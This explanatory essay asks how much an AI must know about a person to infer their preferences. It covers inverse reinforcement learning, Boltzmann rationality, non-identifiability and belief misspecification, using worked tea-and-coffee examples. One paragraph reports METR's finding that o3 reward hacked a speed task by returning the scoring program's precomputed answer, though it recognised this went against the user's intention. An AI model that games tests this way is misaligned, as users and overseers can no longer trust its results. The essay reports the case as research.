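# How much an AI must know about a person to follow them reliably

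## What it means to model a principal

To model a principal is to build a description of a person from which an AI system can work out what that person wants. The principal is whoever the system acts for. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) counts users, designers and companies as principals. The word comes from economics, where an employer is a principal and an employee is an agent. One body of research studies machines that infer a person's goal from their actions, mostly using mathematics and small simulated worlds. A newer body of research tests language-model assistants that take instructions in ordinary sentences. Both raise the question of how much a system must know about a person to follow them reliably.

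What an assistant can do determines which facts about a person it needs to know. Suppose someone tells a household assistant, "get me a drink". The request doesn't specify whether they want something hot, whether they avoid caffeine this late in the day, how long they will wait, or whether the assistant may use a flatmate's milk. If the kitchen has only tap water, the assistant needs to know only that the speaker wants a drink. If the kitchen has a full cupboard and a kettle, the speaker's taste also matters, and if the assistant has a credit card and a delivery app, so does the speaker's budget.

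In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), of the data company Labelbox, built 205 test scenarios around requests of this sort. Each has a short instruction and requirements that an assistant can discover only by looking around. For example, a user who asks for Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment may still want emergency contacts to get through. The best of the 16 models tested met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. That figure is a poor measure of how often everyday requests go wrong, because the researchers discarded every scenario that all the models passed, and newer models have since overtaken the ones they used. The scenarios do show that a clear request can omit most of what determines whether the result is good.

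### Reward functions, policies and behavioural models

A reward function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person wants more. For the drink, it might give tea 2 and coffee 0. A policy is a rule that fixes which action an agent takes in each situation, or with what probability. "Boils the kettle at four o'clock and makes tea" is part of a policy, and it describes what someone does but not why. The difference matters when circumstances change. If the kettle breaks, an assistant can't use the policy to decide what to do, but the reward function still ranks tea above coffee and would justify a trip to the café downstairs. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

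Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a problem Ng and Russell set out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. It reverses ordinary planning, which starts from a reward function and produces actions that score well on it. A robot that simply adopts the inferred reward function as its own ends up with the wrong goals. In an interview with the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described a robot that learns a reward function this way from someone's morning routine, then washes its own face and tries to drink coffee. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues consider this flaw easy to fix in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They give the robot the fixed objective of doing well by the human's reward function, which it has to learn. This is the idea behind assistance games, in which a person and an AI share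 one reward function that only the person knows.

A person's actions don't show the reasons behind them, so every IRL method needs an assumption about how preferences produce actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this assumption the behavioural model. The simplest behavioural model assumes that the person always chooses the best option, so a single mistake can permanently rule out a true hypothesis. If someone who prefers tea once picks up coffee by mistake, the model treats "prefers tea" as impossible, however often they choose tea afterwards.

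Boltzmann rationality is the usual way to allow for slips. It assumes that people choose better options more often, with a probability that grows exponentially in the option's value:

P(a) ∝ exp(βU(a))

Here a is an option, U(a) is its value to the person, and β measures how reliably the person picks what is better for them. Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all the options gives a probability. At β = 0, every option is equally likely. As β grows, the probability of the best option approaches 1. For tasks with many steps, Hadfield-Menell replaces U(a) with the total reward the person can expect after taking action a and acting optimally from then on, with later rewards counting somewhat less.

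*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives why the Boltzmann rule uses an exponential rather than some other function that rises with value. Suppose an observer knows only that a person's expected reward falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Many patterns of choice fit that description. The one with maximum entropy, which adds no further assumption about the choices, is the Boltzmann rule, and each value of ε corresponds to exactly one value of β.

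This is a good argument for using the formula when we don't know how a person errs, but a weaker one for treating it as a description of how people behave, because their mistakes often have a pattern that an observer may well know. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) proposes a replacement that allows for systematic error. It argues that if the Boltzmann rule cannot explain what people do even when researchers know the reward, nobody can use it to infer the correct reward from their behavior.

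### One cup of tea

For example, someone is offered tea or coffee and takes tea. The AI considers two hypotheses, that the person prefers tea and that they prefer coffee. Under the first, tea is worth 2 and coffee 0; under the second, these values are reversed. The AI sets β = 1 and starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of 0.5.

A person who prefers tea takes it with probability

e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 1) = 0.88

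and a person who prefers coffee takes tea, by a slip, with probability

e⁰ / (e⁰ + e²) = 1 / 8.39 = 0.12.

Bayes' rule weighs each hypothesis by how well it predicted the choice:

P(prefers tea | took tea) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88.

One cup of tea has raised the AI's belief from 0.5 to 0.88. The result equals the first probability only because the starting odds are even and 0.88 and 0.12 happen to sum to 1. A second cup of tea, with the same probabilities, would raise the belief to 0.98. A coffee on the second day would instead return it to 0.5, since the two observations are equally strong evidence in opposite directions.

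This is a simple example of Bayesian IRL, which needs a behavioural model and a prior, the spread of belief over reward functions before any observation. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists other behavioural models that can be used. One applies the exponential rule to whole sequences of actions instead of single choices. Another assumes the person acts rationally except for occasional lapses. Changing the model changes only the likelihoods in Bayes' rule, which are 0.88 and 0.12 in the example.

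The AI observed only that the person took tea. Everything else in the calculation was an assumption: that the person knew about the coffee, that their β is 1, that the drinks differ in value by 2, and that only the taste of the drink mattered. The same calculation would give 0.88 for a guest who took tea because the host had just made a pot.

### How detailed the model can be

Models of a person differ in how many situations they cover. In rising order of detail:

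- A table of responses to commands ("get me a drink" → bring tea) predicts which response will satisfy the person for each command in the table, and predicts nothing for a command that is missing or for the day the tea runs out.
- A policy predicts what the person will do in the situations it covers, but cannot tell a deliberate choice from a slip, or predict what the person would want where they have never had to act.
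- A reward function with a behavioural model predicts choices among new combinations of options and how often the person will slip, but not errors that follow a pattern its behavioural model lacks.
- A model that adds beliefs and biases can also predict that someone will take tea because they wrongly think the coffee is finished, but it cannot predict how the same person will vote or bring up a child.
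- A whole-person model, if anyone could build a perfect one, would predict an individual's judgements and behaviour across all areas of life, though it might still fail to mark which of those behaviours express what the person wants.

A simulation of every atom in a tea drinker would predict each cup they drink, but it would contain no entry labelled "prefers tea". Someone would still have to decide which features of the simulation count as wanting. Whether an AI ever needs a model that detailed is disputed.

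Detail in this sense has little to do with size. A table of ten thousand commands takes up far more memory than a reward function with two numbers, but the reward function still applies in kitchens nobody has seen. A model at any level of detail can also be partial, meaning that it makes predictions only for some situations, actions or features. The tea-and-coffee model is an extreme case, since it predicts nothing about lunch.

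An AI that models a person with a reward function instead of a policy can correct the person's mistakes, but it can also override choices that were deliberate. Hadfield-Menell gives the example of a robot that makes coffee for someone who orders from a menu each morning while half awake and sometimes chooses badly. A robot that copies the orders repeats the mistakes. One that infers a reward function over many mornings can learn to override them, and so serve the person better than their own orders would. But suppose the person also has a weekly calorie budget, and usually chooses rich drinks but occasionally a lighter one, depending on what else they expect to eat. If the robot's model leaves out the budget, it treats the light drinks as mistakes and soon makes only rich ones, whereas the copying robot, despite its cruder model, would have respected the diet.

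Adding beliefs and biases means changing the behavioural model itself. *Human irrationality* (2021) does this by altering a perfectly rational planner's calculation one part at a time. If the planner overestimates or underestimates the chance of good outcomes, it shows a kind of optimism or pessimism. Distorting the rewards before the planner adds them up can produce loss aversion, and a planner that counts only the immediate reward is short-sighted. Each change adds at least one quantity that the AI has to know or estimate for each person, so a richer model is more accurate when those quantities are correct, but it is harder to get them all right.

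### Representing a preference and acting on it

How much an AI must represent about its principal is a separate question from what form that information takes and whether it affects what the AI does, though the three are easy to confuse.

The Bayesian calculator above has an explicit model of the person. It stores a probability for "prefers tea", and an engineer can open the program and read 0.88. A system that has learned from millions of human ratings may have no such variable and still bring tea to tea drinkers, in which case its model is implicit. Kumar and Garrabrant, two AI safety researchers who have argued for more work on systems that avoid modelling humans, concede that implicit models are hard to keep out. Their example is an AI that designs a mass transit network for a city. Nobody has asked it about people, but it is difficult even to state the task without information about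 the passengers. They add that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever set them. So a system built without an explicit model of people may still have knowledge of them, and that knowledge is harder to inspect.

Kumar and Garrabrant also distinguish what people would want on reflection from the procedures that stand in for it, such as approval or what looks good to someone in a hurry. A model that predicts very accurately when a person clicks "yes" is a model of the procedure, not of what the person would want on reflection. In the kitchen example, it would predict whether the speaker thanks the assistant for the cup. That is close to predicting whether they wanted tea, but how close varies from day to day.

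An AI can also represent a preference well and act against it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, describes programming tasks on which OpenAI's model o3 cheated. One task called for fast code, and o3 wrote code that found and returned the answer the scoring program had already computed. METR then asked o3 ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its actions had been in line with what users wanted, so it did not always act against a preference it recognized. But when it did, the cause was not ignorance of the user. Instructions not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried them.

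Models more than a year newer can also act without a stated task. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with a row of x's partway through a task, leaving the history, the current observation and the available actions unchanged. An agent that depended on the user's goal would probably ask for it. GPT-5.6-Sol carried on with ordinary actions in 81.3% of its responses in ALFWorld, a simulated household, 94.6% in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 36.7% in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. In some responses, not necessarily from this model, the agent noted that the task was missing and proceeded anyway. GPT-5.6-Sol may sometimes have guessed the task from its earlier steps, which were still in view, so these percentages are upper limits on how often it acted with no idea of the goal. Even so, agents can evidently produce a good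 deal of competent-looking behaviour without a statement of what the user asked for.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied where such failures arise. They placed language-model agents in text-based grid worlds, estimated what the agents believed about their surroundings, and used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to estimate how much the agents valued each action. Their results suggest that some failures came from how the agents acted on the information available to them, rather than from a lack of information. Because the study measured beliefs about a maze-like world, it supports the point about principals only by analogy.

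The distinction affects how to respond when the assistant brings coffee to the tea drinker. If it had assigned a probability of 0.88 to "prefers coffee", it was trying to help and guessed wrong, and another week of observation, or a question, would probably correct the error. If it had assigned 0.88 to "prefers tea" but brought coffee because the coffee was nearer and either drink would complete the task, learning more about the drinker would not change what it did.

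## Why behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

Many reward functions lead to the same behaviour, so an AI could watch the tea drinker for years, record every cup correctly, and still be unable to work out what the person wants. Ng and Russell noticed this in their original paper on IRL. Their simplest example is the reward function that gives every outcome zero. It makes all actions equally good, so whatever the person does is optimal.

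*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this problem degeneracy. One fix is to require that the observed behaviour be the only optimal behaviour. This rules out the zero function, but the blog post *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes in its summary of the paper that it still allows functions arbitrarily close to zero. For example, a function that gives tea 0.0001 and coffee 0 makes tea the only optimal choice. The paper suggests picking the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible heuristic, but the behaviour does not show that it picks the right function.

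### What more observation can settle

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Adding 100 to the value of every drink, or doubling every value, does not change the order of preference. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates this from the ambiguity that comes from observing someone in too few environments. If a person walks through the park to a café every day, they may want the coffee or the walk. If the café closed for a week, the two explanations would predict different behaviour. Observing a person in every possible environment would remove this second kind of ambiguity if the person always acted optimally.

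It might seem that a person who sometimes slips gives more away, since the frequency of slips carries information about how much better one option is than another. It does, but many reward functions still fit. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all of them when the person is noisily rational over many steps:

r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a|s) − γ E[ν_{t+1}(s′)] + ν_t(s)

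Here π_t(a|s) is the observed probability of action a in situation s at time t, γ is the weight on the next step relative to this one, and E is the average over the situations s′ that may follow. The function ν can assign any number to any situation, as long as it is zero at the end. Each choice of ν gives a different reward function, but all these reward functions produce exactly the observed behaviour.

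Behaviour alone does not reveal preferences because the ν terms cancel. Ignoring discounting, suppose someone gains 5 for putting on a coat and loses 5 at the next step whatever they do. This changes none of their decisions, so watching them cannot reveal whether the 5 is there. The 5 matters if an assistant finds a way to collect it and avoid the loss, because the assistant would then have a reason to help the person into coats repeatedly.

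More data from the same environment doesn't resolve which reward function produced the behaviour. In a numerical example, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) starts from a random reward function, computes the optimal policy, and searches for a reward function that reproduces that policy. The search has complete information about the policy and the environment, so the remaining ambiguity isn't due to statistical error.

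These results also assume that the observer knows how much the person cares about the future (their discount factor). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) drops that assumption. With demonstrations from only two experts in a toy environment, some reward function reproduced both experts' behaviour for every pair of discount factors tried. About 40% of those reward functions generalised badly to new tasks. With the full sets of demonstrations, only the true discount factors fitted. So observation can reveal much about how a person plans if the observer already knows what kind of planner the person is.

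### The planner and the reward

In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) ask what happens when the observer doesn't know this. They describe behaviour π as the output of a planner p applied to a reward function R, so p(R) = π. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A behavioural model, as used so far, is an assumption about p.

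They then assume that the AI knows the policy π and the environment perfectly, so it can predict everything the person will do and can learn nothing more by watching. The AI has to find the planner p and the reward function R that produced the policy. If p can be any function from rewards to policies, every reward function is a candidate, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and outputs π.

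A person drinks tea at 4 p.m. and coffee at 11 p.m., then sleeps badly. Each pair below produces exactly this pattern.

| Planner | Reward in the afternoon | Reward at night | What would serve the person best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | tea 1, coffee 0 | tea 0, coffee 1 | tea, then coffee |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | tea −1, coffee 0 | tea 0, coffee −1 | coffee, then tea |
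| Indifferent: outputs tea, then coffee, whatever the reward | tea 0, coffee 0 | tea 0, coffee 0 | anything |
| Short-sighted: counts the taste and overlooks the lost sleep | tea 1, coffee 0 | tea 0, coffee −2 | tea both times |

In the last row, coffee at night scores +1 for its taste and −3 for lost sleep, and the planner accounts only for the taste. Most people would pick this row because they know that people generally want to sleep. But the AI has seen the same drinks in all four cases, and each case leads to a different recommendation.

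The Boltzmann rule has a milder version of the problem. In the earlier calculation, β = 1 and a difference of 2 between the drinks gave a 0.88 chance of tea. β = 2 and a difference of 1 also give 0.88, because the formula depends only on β times the difference. An erratic person with a strong preference therefore looks just like a careful person with a weak one. Setting β = −1 and swapping the values of tea and coffee gives 0.88 too, as in the anti-rational row.

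Economists and computer scientists interpret the same formula for choice probabilities differently. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares IRL with the economic study of repeated choices, which arrived at the formula independently. In the economists' models, the person always chooses optimally but knows something the observer doesn't, such as that they have a sore throat. An occasional coffee is then the right choice for a hidden reason, whereas under the reading used so far, it is a slip. An assistant should correct a slip and respect a hidden reason, but it can't tell which it is seeing from choice frequencies alone.

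*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, by Mindermann and Armstrong, gives a fuller version of the argument, which bounds how badly an AI could do if it picked the wrong pair. The bound is on regret, the amount by which a course of action falls short of the best one. Let R be the reward function with the largest gap, G, between the best and worst possible courses. Whatever the AI does scores in either the lower or the upper half of that range. Its regret is at least G/2 under R if it scores in the lower half, and at least G/2 under −R if it scores in the upper half. Since behaviour excludes neither R nor −R, the AI can't guarantee that its regret will be less than half of the worst possible. This is a worst case, and the bound doesn't indicate how likely it is.

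### Why simplicity does not help

When many hypotheses fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this doesn't work for inferring preferences from behaviour. Each hypothesis is a pair, made up of a person's preferences and a way of acting on them. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Let H be the shortest program that outputs the person's behaviour. Any pair that fits must reproduce that behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than H.

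The three degenerate pairs, in the first three rows of the table, are barely longer than H. For the rational pair, a programmer adds a reward function that returns 1 when an action matches H and 0 otherwise, and a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. For the anti-rational pair, the programmer also adds two minus signs. The indifferent pair uses H itself as the planner and zero as the reward. The short-sighted pair needs a number for how bad the lost sleep is, which the record of drinks doesn't include. A full account of one person would need a great many such numbers.

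The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true pair has the shortest description. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore limit the claim to languages in which simple operations, such as finding a maximum or changing a sign, take little code. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones. In support, they note that people disagree about what counts as rational, both between and within cultures, and that centuries of work have produced no simple rule for separating a person's wants from their mistakes.

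Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't identify a person's preferences. Reversing both the planner and the reward in the sensible pair adds only a couple of minus signs, so the two pairs are almost equally simple. An AI that relied on simplicity would have no good reason to conclude that a person wants to sleep rather than lie awake.

Yet people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these beliefs normative assumptions, and observation alone cannot supply them. They give the example of a spelling bee contestant who gets a word wrong, swears, calls themselves an idiot and blushes. An AI could adopt the rule that embarrassment is evidence that someone has failed at something they wanted to do. It would have to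 treat embarrassment only as evidence, since an AI that aimed to minimise embarrassment might keep people away from spelling bees.

Preference inference can still succeed under the theorem, but it requires some assumption about the person that does not come from the data. In IRL, the behavioural model is that assumption. It is harder to say how much must be assumed, and whether anyone can get it right for a whole human life.

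### The easy goal inference problem

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had raised that question earlier, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagines a developer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The developer has to produce a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. The problem is "easy" because it removes every practical obstacle to collecting and processing data, but Christiano still considered it wide open.

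The table is enough if the AI only has to do as well as the person. A perfect copy of the person would bring coffee at eleven at night. To do better, the AI has to depart from the table somewhere, and the table doesn't show which entries are mistakes. That information has to come from a model of the person's errors, which Christiano calls "the main affair". He doubts that ordinary machine learning can supply it, because models are usually judged by how accurately they predict. The four rows above predict equally well. He thinks writing the model of errors by hand would be about as hard as writing a complete model of human behaviour.

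Christiano concedes that the problem is solvable in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people act roughly rationally and a simple model of error is roughly right. In the largest published use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate travellers' preferences, including how they trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. This improved route quality by 16–24% without a theory of human irrationality. Most drivers plausibly know roughly how to get what they want from a journey, and their wrong turns plausibly look enough like random noise for a simple model of error to work. Christiano doesn't expect the approach to extend to designing a city, running a company or setting policy.

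### Learning the biases from data

If nobody can write the model of errors by hand, an AI might be able to learn it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests this idea. It describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. An AI with the wrong model of error might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

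Because of the planner-reward argument, the researchers needed two extra assumptions. The first is that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, so that evidence from one task bears on another. This isn't enough, since an anti-rational planner could also be consistent from task to task. The second assumption is therefore either that the person is close to optimal or that the AI already knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks. The researchers built one method around each of these alternatives.

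Simulated agents stood in for people, moving around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried a positive or negative reward. There were six planners: an optimal one, a short-sighted one, one overconfident and one underconfident about where its moves would lead, and two that overvalued immediate rewards, only one of which anticipated doing so. Each also had a noisy version. A neural network learned the planner from 8,000 demonstrations, and the researchers then used the network to infer rewards.

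Comparing inferred rewards with true ones number by number would be a poor test. As *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains, rewards that agree almost everywhere can lead to very different behaviour. Shah and colleagues instead planned with the inferred rewards and measured how much of the achievable true reward this earned, on average across the twelve agents:

| What the method assumed or learned | Share of achievable reward |
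|---|---|
| Assumed an optimal person | 67.0% |
| Assumed a Boltzmann-rational person | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner, with rewards known for 7,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| Learned the planner, starting from a near-optimal one | 86.4% |
| Learned the planner with neither kind of help | 2.6% |

Learning the planner therefore gained between 7 and 10 percentage points over the better of the two fixed assumptions. But the neural network planned only approximately, which reduced the reward it recovered. When the person was optimal, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward and the learned planners about 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the gain from learning, but their full results are more mixed. The exact planner beat the learned ones for all six noise-free agents, including the biased ones, but it recovered less than 10% for two of the noisy agents and averaged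 71.9% overall. Exact planning worked well when the model of the person was slightly wrong, but did worse than learning when the model was badly wrong.

The method with neither kind of help predicted the agents' moves in new mazes better than any other method. For the optimal agent, it was right 72.4% of the time, against 63.6% for the same method with a near-optimal start. Yet it recovered almost none of the reward. This is the gap Christiano described between predicting what agents will do and learning what they want.

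Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, skip the planner and train a neural network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the correct rewards. The network scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' grid tasks. In a simulated robotics task, the demonstrator reached towards the place where an object should go but never picked anything up. A robot arm trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for an arm trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the gesture made no progress.

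The network also worked with arms that consistently reached for the wrong place, and did better with them than with very noisy ones. A consistent error can be reversed once the network has been trained on enough correct answers, which is why known rewards can separate R from −R when behaviour can't. But someone has to supply those answers, and in most of the robotics experiments a simulator provided rewards for 10,000 states in each of 1,280 tasks. With only 80 tasks and 100 labelled states in each, the method failed almost completely at picking up and placing objects. The method also needs people to behave the same way during training and use. A researcher could set a volunteer tasks with known goals, but the volunteer may plan a laboratory task quite differently from a career. Neither study used real people, so the size of this problem is unknown.

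### Whether there is a reward function to find

All of these methods assume that the person has a reward function. Spizzirri (2026) disputes this in *The Specification Trap*, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. A reward function puts all outcomes on one scale, so any two are either equal or one is better. Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality, mercy and honesty have no common measure, and that some conflicts between them can't be resolved without giving up something important. If he was right, a person torn between telling a dying friend the truth and sparing them distress may have no underlying reward values that settle the choice, in which case an AI that infers such values from what the person finally said is inventing them.

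Christiano allowed for something similar when he suggested that cognitive science might one day answer his problem with "Your question wasn't well defined." Some evidence also suggests that people's accounts of their own values are unstable. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a study in which changing the order of the questions changed the answers. This fits Berlin's view, but people might also have stable preferences and report them inaccurately.

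A common technical response is to keep several reward functions and rule out only the options that are worse than another option on all of them. Spizzirri replies that this postpones the difficulty, because the AI must eventually choose among the options that remain. It then needs weights for the competing values, an arbitrary way to break ties, or a person to ask, and he argues that asking about every decision doesn't scale. That seems right for a system making thousands of decisions an hour, but much less so for a household assistant. Spizzirri accepts fixed specifications for limited tools under outside supervision, and says his argument doesn't prove every workaround impossible.

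Armstrong responds to this worry by suggesting that partial preferences may be enough. An AI can work from the limited comparisons people do make, without a complete ranking of every possible outcome. An assistant can know that the tea drinker would rather sleep than lie awake, even if the tea drinker has no view on liberty versus equality. The rule about embarrassment similarly helps with many cases and leaves the rest open.

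Partial preferences can still conflict. Suppose the tea drinker wants to sleep but has also promised a colleague a report by morning. At eleven at night, the assistant must choose between tea, which would suit the wish to sleep, and coffee, which would help with the report, so it again needs a weight for each preference. It could ask the person, and the answer would settle what to bring tonight even if they have no general view on how much sleep to give up for a promise.

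## Which mistakes about a person corrupt the inference

No behavioural model fits anyone perfectly, and researchers call the mismatch misspecification. Some mismatches leave the inferred preference intact while others reverse it, and the size of a mismatch poorly predicts how wrong the inference will be. An AI can badly misjudge how careless someone is and still identify their favourite drink, but one mislabelled tin can lead it to conclude that their favourite is the drink they like least.

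### What the person believes

Take the earlier example, in which the favourite drink is worth 2, the other is worth 0, and β is 1. A flatmate has now refilled the tins the wrong way round, so the tin marked "tea" holds coffee and the tin marked "coffee" holds tea. The person prefers tea and trusts the labels, so they take the tin marked "tea" with probability 0.88. The AI has looked inside the tins and assumes that the person has too. It records a choice of coffee and calculates

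P(prefers coffee | chose coffee) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88.

The arithmetic is correct, but the AI is now 88% confident of the wrong drink. If a heavy cold stops the person from tasting the difference, a second cup makes the error worse by raising the AI's confidence to 98%.

To avoid the error, the AI has to treat the person's beliefs as unknown too. Suppose it gives a 0.9 chance that the person trusts the labels. Someone who prefers tea would then take the tin of coffee with probability 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.80, and someone who prefers coffee would take it with probability 0.20. The same cup now gives a probability of 0.80 that the person prefers tea, which is right. If the AI has no idea whether the person trusts the labels and puts the chance at 0.5, both probabilities come to 0.5, and the cup is no evidence of which drink the person prefers.

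The AI's error began with how it described the action. It recorded "chose coffee", when "reached for the tin marked tea" was just as true and would have led to the right answer. In a blog post on several ways IRL can go wrong, the AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans point out that real data rarely comes with the actions already labelled. They imagine a video of two pilots in which someone attacks one of them and he hits back by reflex. Whether the blow is evidence about the pilot's values depends on what went on in his head beforehand, which the video doesn't show. An off-the-shelf action-recognition program would label the blow anyway, and the IRL system would use that label.

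### What the person knows

A person's ignorance can mislead the AI in the same way as a false belief. In one of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone walks to a café that has already closed. If the AI assumes they knew the opening hours, it has to find another reason for the trip, such as wanting a walk. In another, someone takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective. They may believe it works, they may have picked up the wrong pill, or they may want its side effects, and each explanation supports a different conclusion about their preferences.

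Forgetting is even harder to model, because people forget some things and remember others. If someone keeps resetting the same password because they keep forgetting it, an AI that sees only their laptop's key presses may conclude that resetting the password was their aim.

A person can also know more than the AI. A tea drinker may skip the milk because they noticed it has gone off. An AI that hasn't noticed will infer that they like black tea and keep serving it after someone buys fresh milk. The AI can be wrong about which options the person had, or about whether they were trying to get a drink or to show the AI what they like, but those mistakes are more about the situation than the person.

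### Wrong beliefs about how a device works

People often misjudge what their own actions will do, so they brake too late on an icy road or hit a tennis ball into the net. *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, by Reddy, Dragan and Levine, starts from the idea that an apparent blunder may be nearly optimal in the world as the person imagines it. An AI that knew this imagined world could work out from the blunder what the person was trying to do.

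In the first stage of their method, the person performs tasks whose goals the AI already knows. The AI assumes that the person is noisily rational and searches for the beliefs about the device that would make their actions most probable. In the second stage, it holds those beliefs fixed and infers the person's goals in new tasks. Shah and colleagues' experiments used known rewards in the same way as the known goals here.

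One known task isn't enough for an AI to infer what a person believes each button does. If the person only ever steers towards a single target, the AI can explain everything they do by supposing they think every button leads to that target. Several targets rule this out, because the same beliefs have to explain the person's actions for all of them. A second constraint, that the person expects only results that some available action could really produce, also helped when their beliefs were close to the truth.

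Researchers gave artificial users in a simulated grid world badly wrong beliefs about how their moves worked. Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which assumes that users' beliefs are true, could not learn what these users wanted. A method that estimated goals and beliefs at the same time did better than random behaviour but much worse than the two-stage method.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a computer game about landing a spacecraft between two flags by firing its thrusters. They played as though gravity were weaker than it is in the game, and often crashed. The beliefs that best fitted their play described a slower game than the real one. For each key press, the assistant then worked out where the player expected the craft to go, and fired whichever thruster would take it there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often, both by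 statistically significant margins. They also made 84 control actions a minute instead of 18. On a seven-point scale, they rated whether their *intended* actions were carried out at an average of 5.25 with help and 2.75 without. When the question left out the word "intended", the averages were 5.50 with help and 4.83 without, a difference that could be chance.

Nobody can check the inferred beliefs against what the players believed, so the evidence for them is that the assistance worked. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which would probably help anyone with ordinary reflexes. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may understand a device well but lack the mental resources to plan with that understanding. Their models of belief in the continuous tasks had at most seven adjustable numbers, and a model of a person's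 beliefs about their health or job would need far more.

### Procrastination and long plans

For people with a fixed discount factor, a plan that looks best today still looks best tomorrow. But real people put things off, and a common model of this is hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of something d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience.

Suppose Alice has k = 1 and a paper to write. Writing it gives her a utility of −1 that day and 2.5 the day after. Writing today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her. Writing tomorrow looks better, at −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33, so she waits. The next day, the calculation is the same, so she waits again. On the last possible day, the only alternative is not writing it, which is worth 0, so she writes it.

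Steinhardt and Evans ran IRL on a procrastinator of this kind, Alice, who had nine days for a task and did it on the ninth. One version of the AI assumed she was rational apart from random slips. A rational person does the task on the first day or not at all, so after six days of waiting the AI was very confident that Alice didn't care about it. At that point it could have done real harm, for example by cancelling her reminders. When she finished the task, the AI's estimate jumped back to roughly where it had started, because it could explain her behavior only by treating her as extremely erratic. A version that also considered hyperbolic discounting never became confident that she didn't care. It only had to allow for the possibility that Alice was a procrastinator.

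An AI can allow for a person's inconsistency and still not know what they want. Steinhardt and Evans also describe Bob, who would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that always worked. To conclude that he may not value smoking, the AI would need a normative assumption, here one drawn from what people know about addiction.

Long plans cause a different error. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. An AI that concludes they enjoy boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. An AI that understands the goal but gets a small detail of the plan wrong may predict less well. If developers choose between models by predictive accuracy, they may pick the one with the wrong preference. The mistake becomes visible when a shortcut to the goal appears, because the AI will expect the person to ignore it.

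The data that companies hold makes this more likely. Companies mostly have short records of many people, too short to show one person carrying out a plan. When they have years of data on one person, it covers only what happened online. For example, it would include the Wikipedia articles a student read, but probably not the exam the student was reading them for.

One objection is that the details of real behaviour would reveal the plan, because people study for an exam differently from how they read for fun. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable but not reassuring. They note that language models with built-in grammatical structure had predicted text worse than cruder models that used only word sequences. Since they wrote, newer language models have learned a good deal of long-range structure from data alone. A large enough predictor may therefore recognise plans better than Steinhardt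 and Evans feared, provided that the record contains the payoff.

### Noise and practice

Getting β wrong does less harm than any of these mistakes. Suppose the AI assumes that β is 1 when the person's is 0.69. If tea is worth 2 more than coffee to the person, they choose tea 80% of the time, whereas a β of 1 would give 88%. After watching many choices, the AI infers a difference of only 1.39, but it still brings tea. With ten drinks, all the differences would shrink by the same proportion and the order would stay the same.

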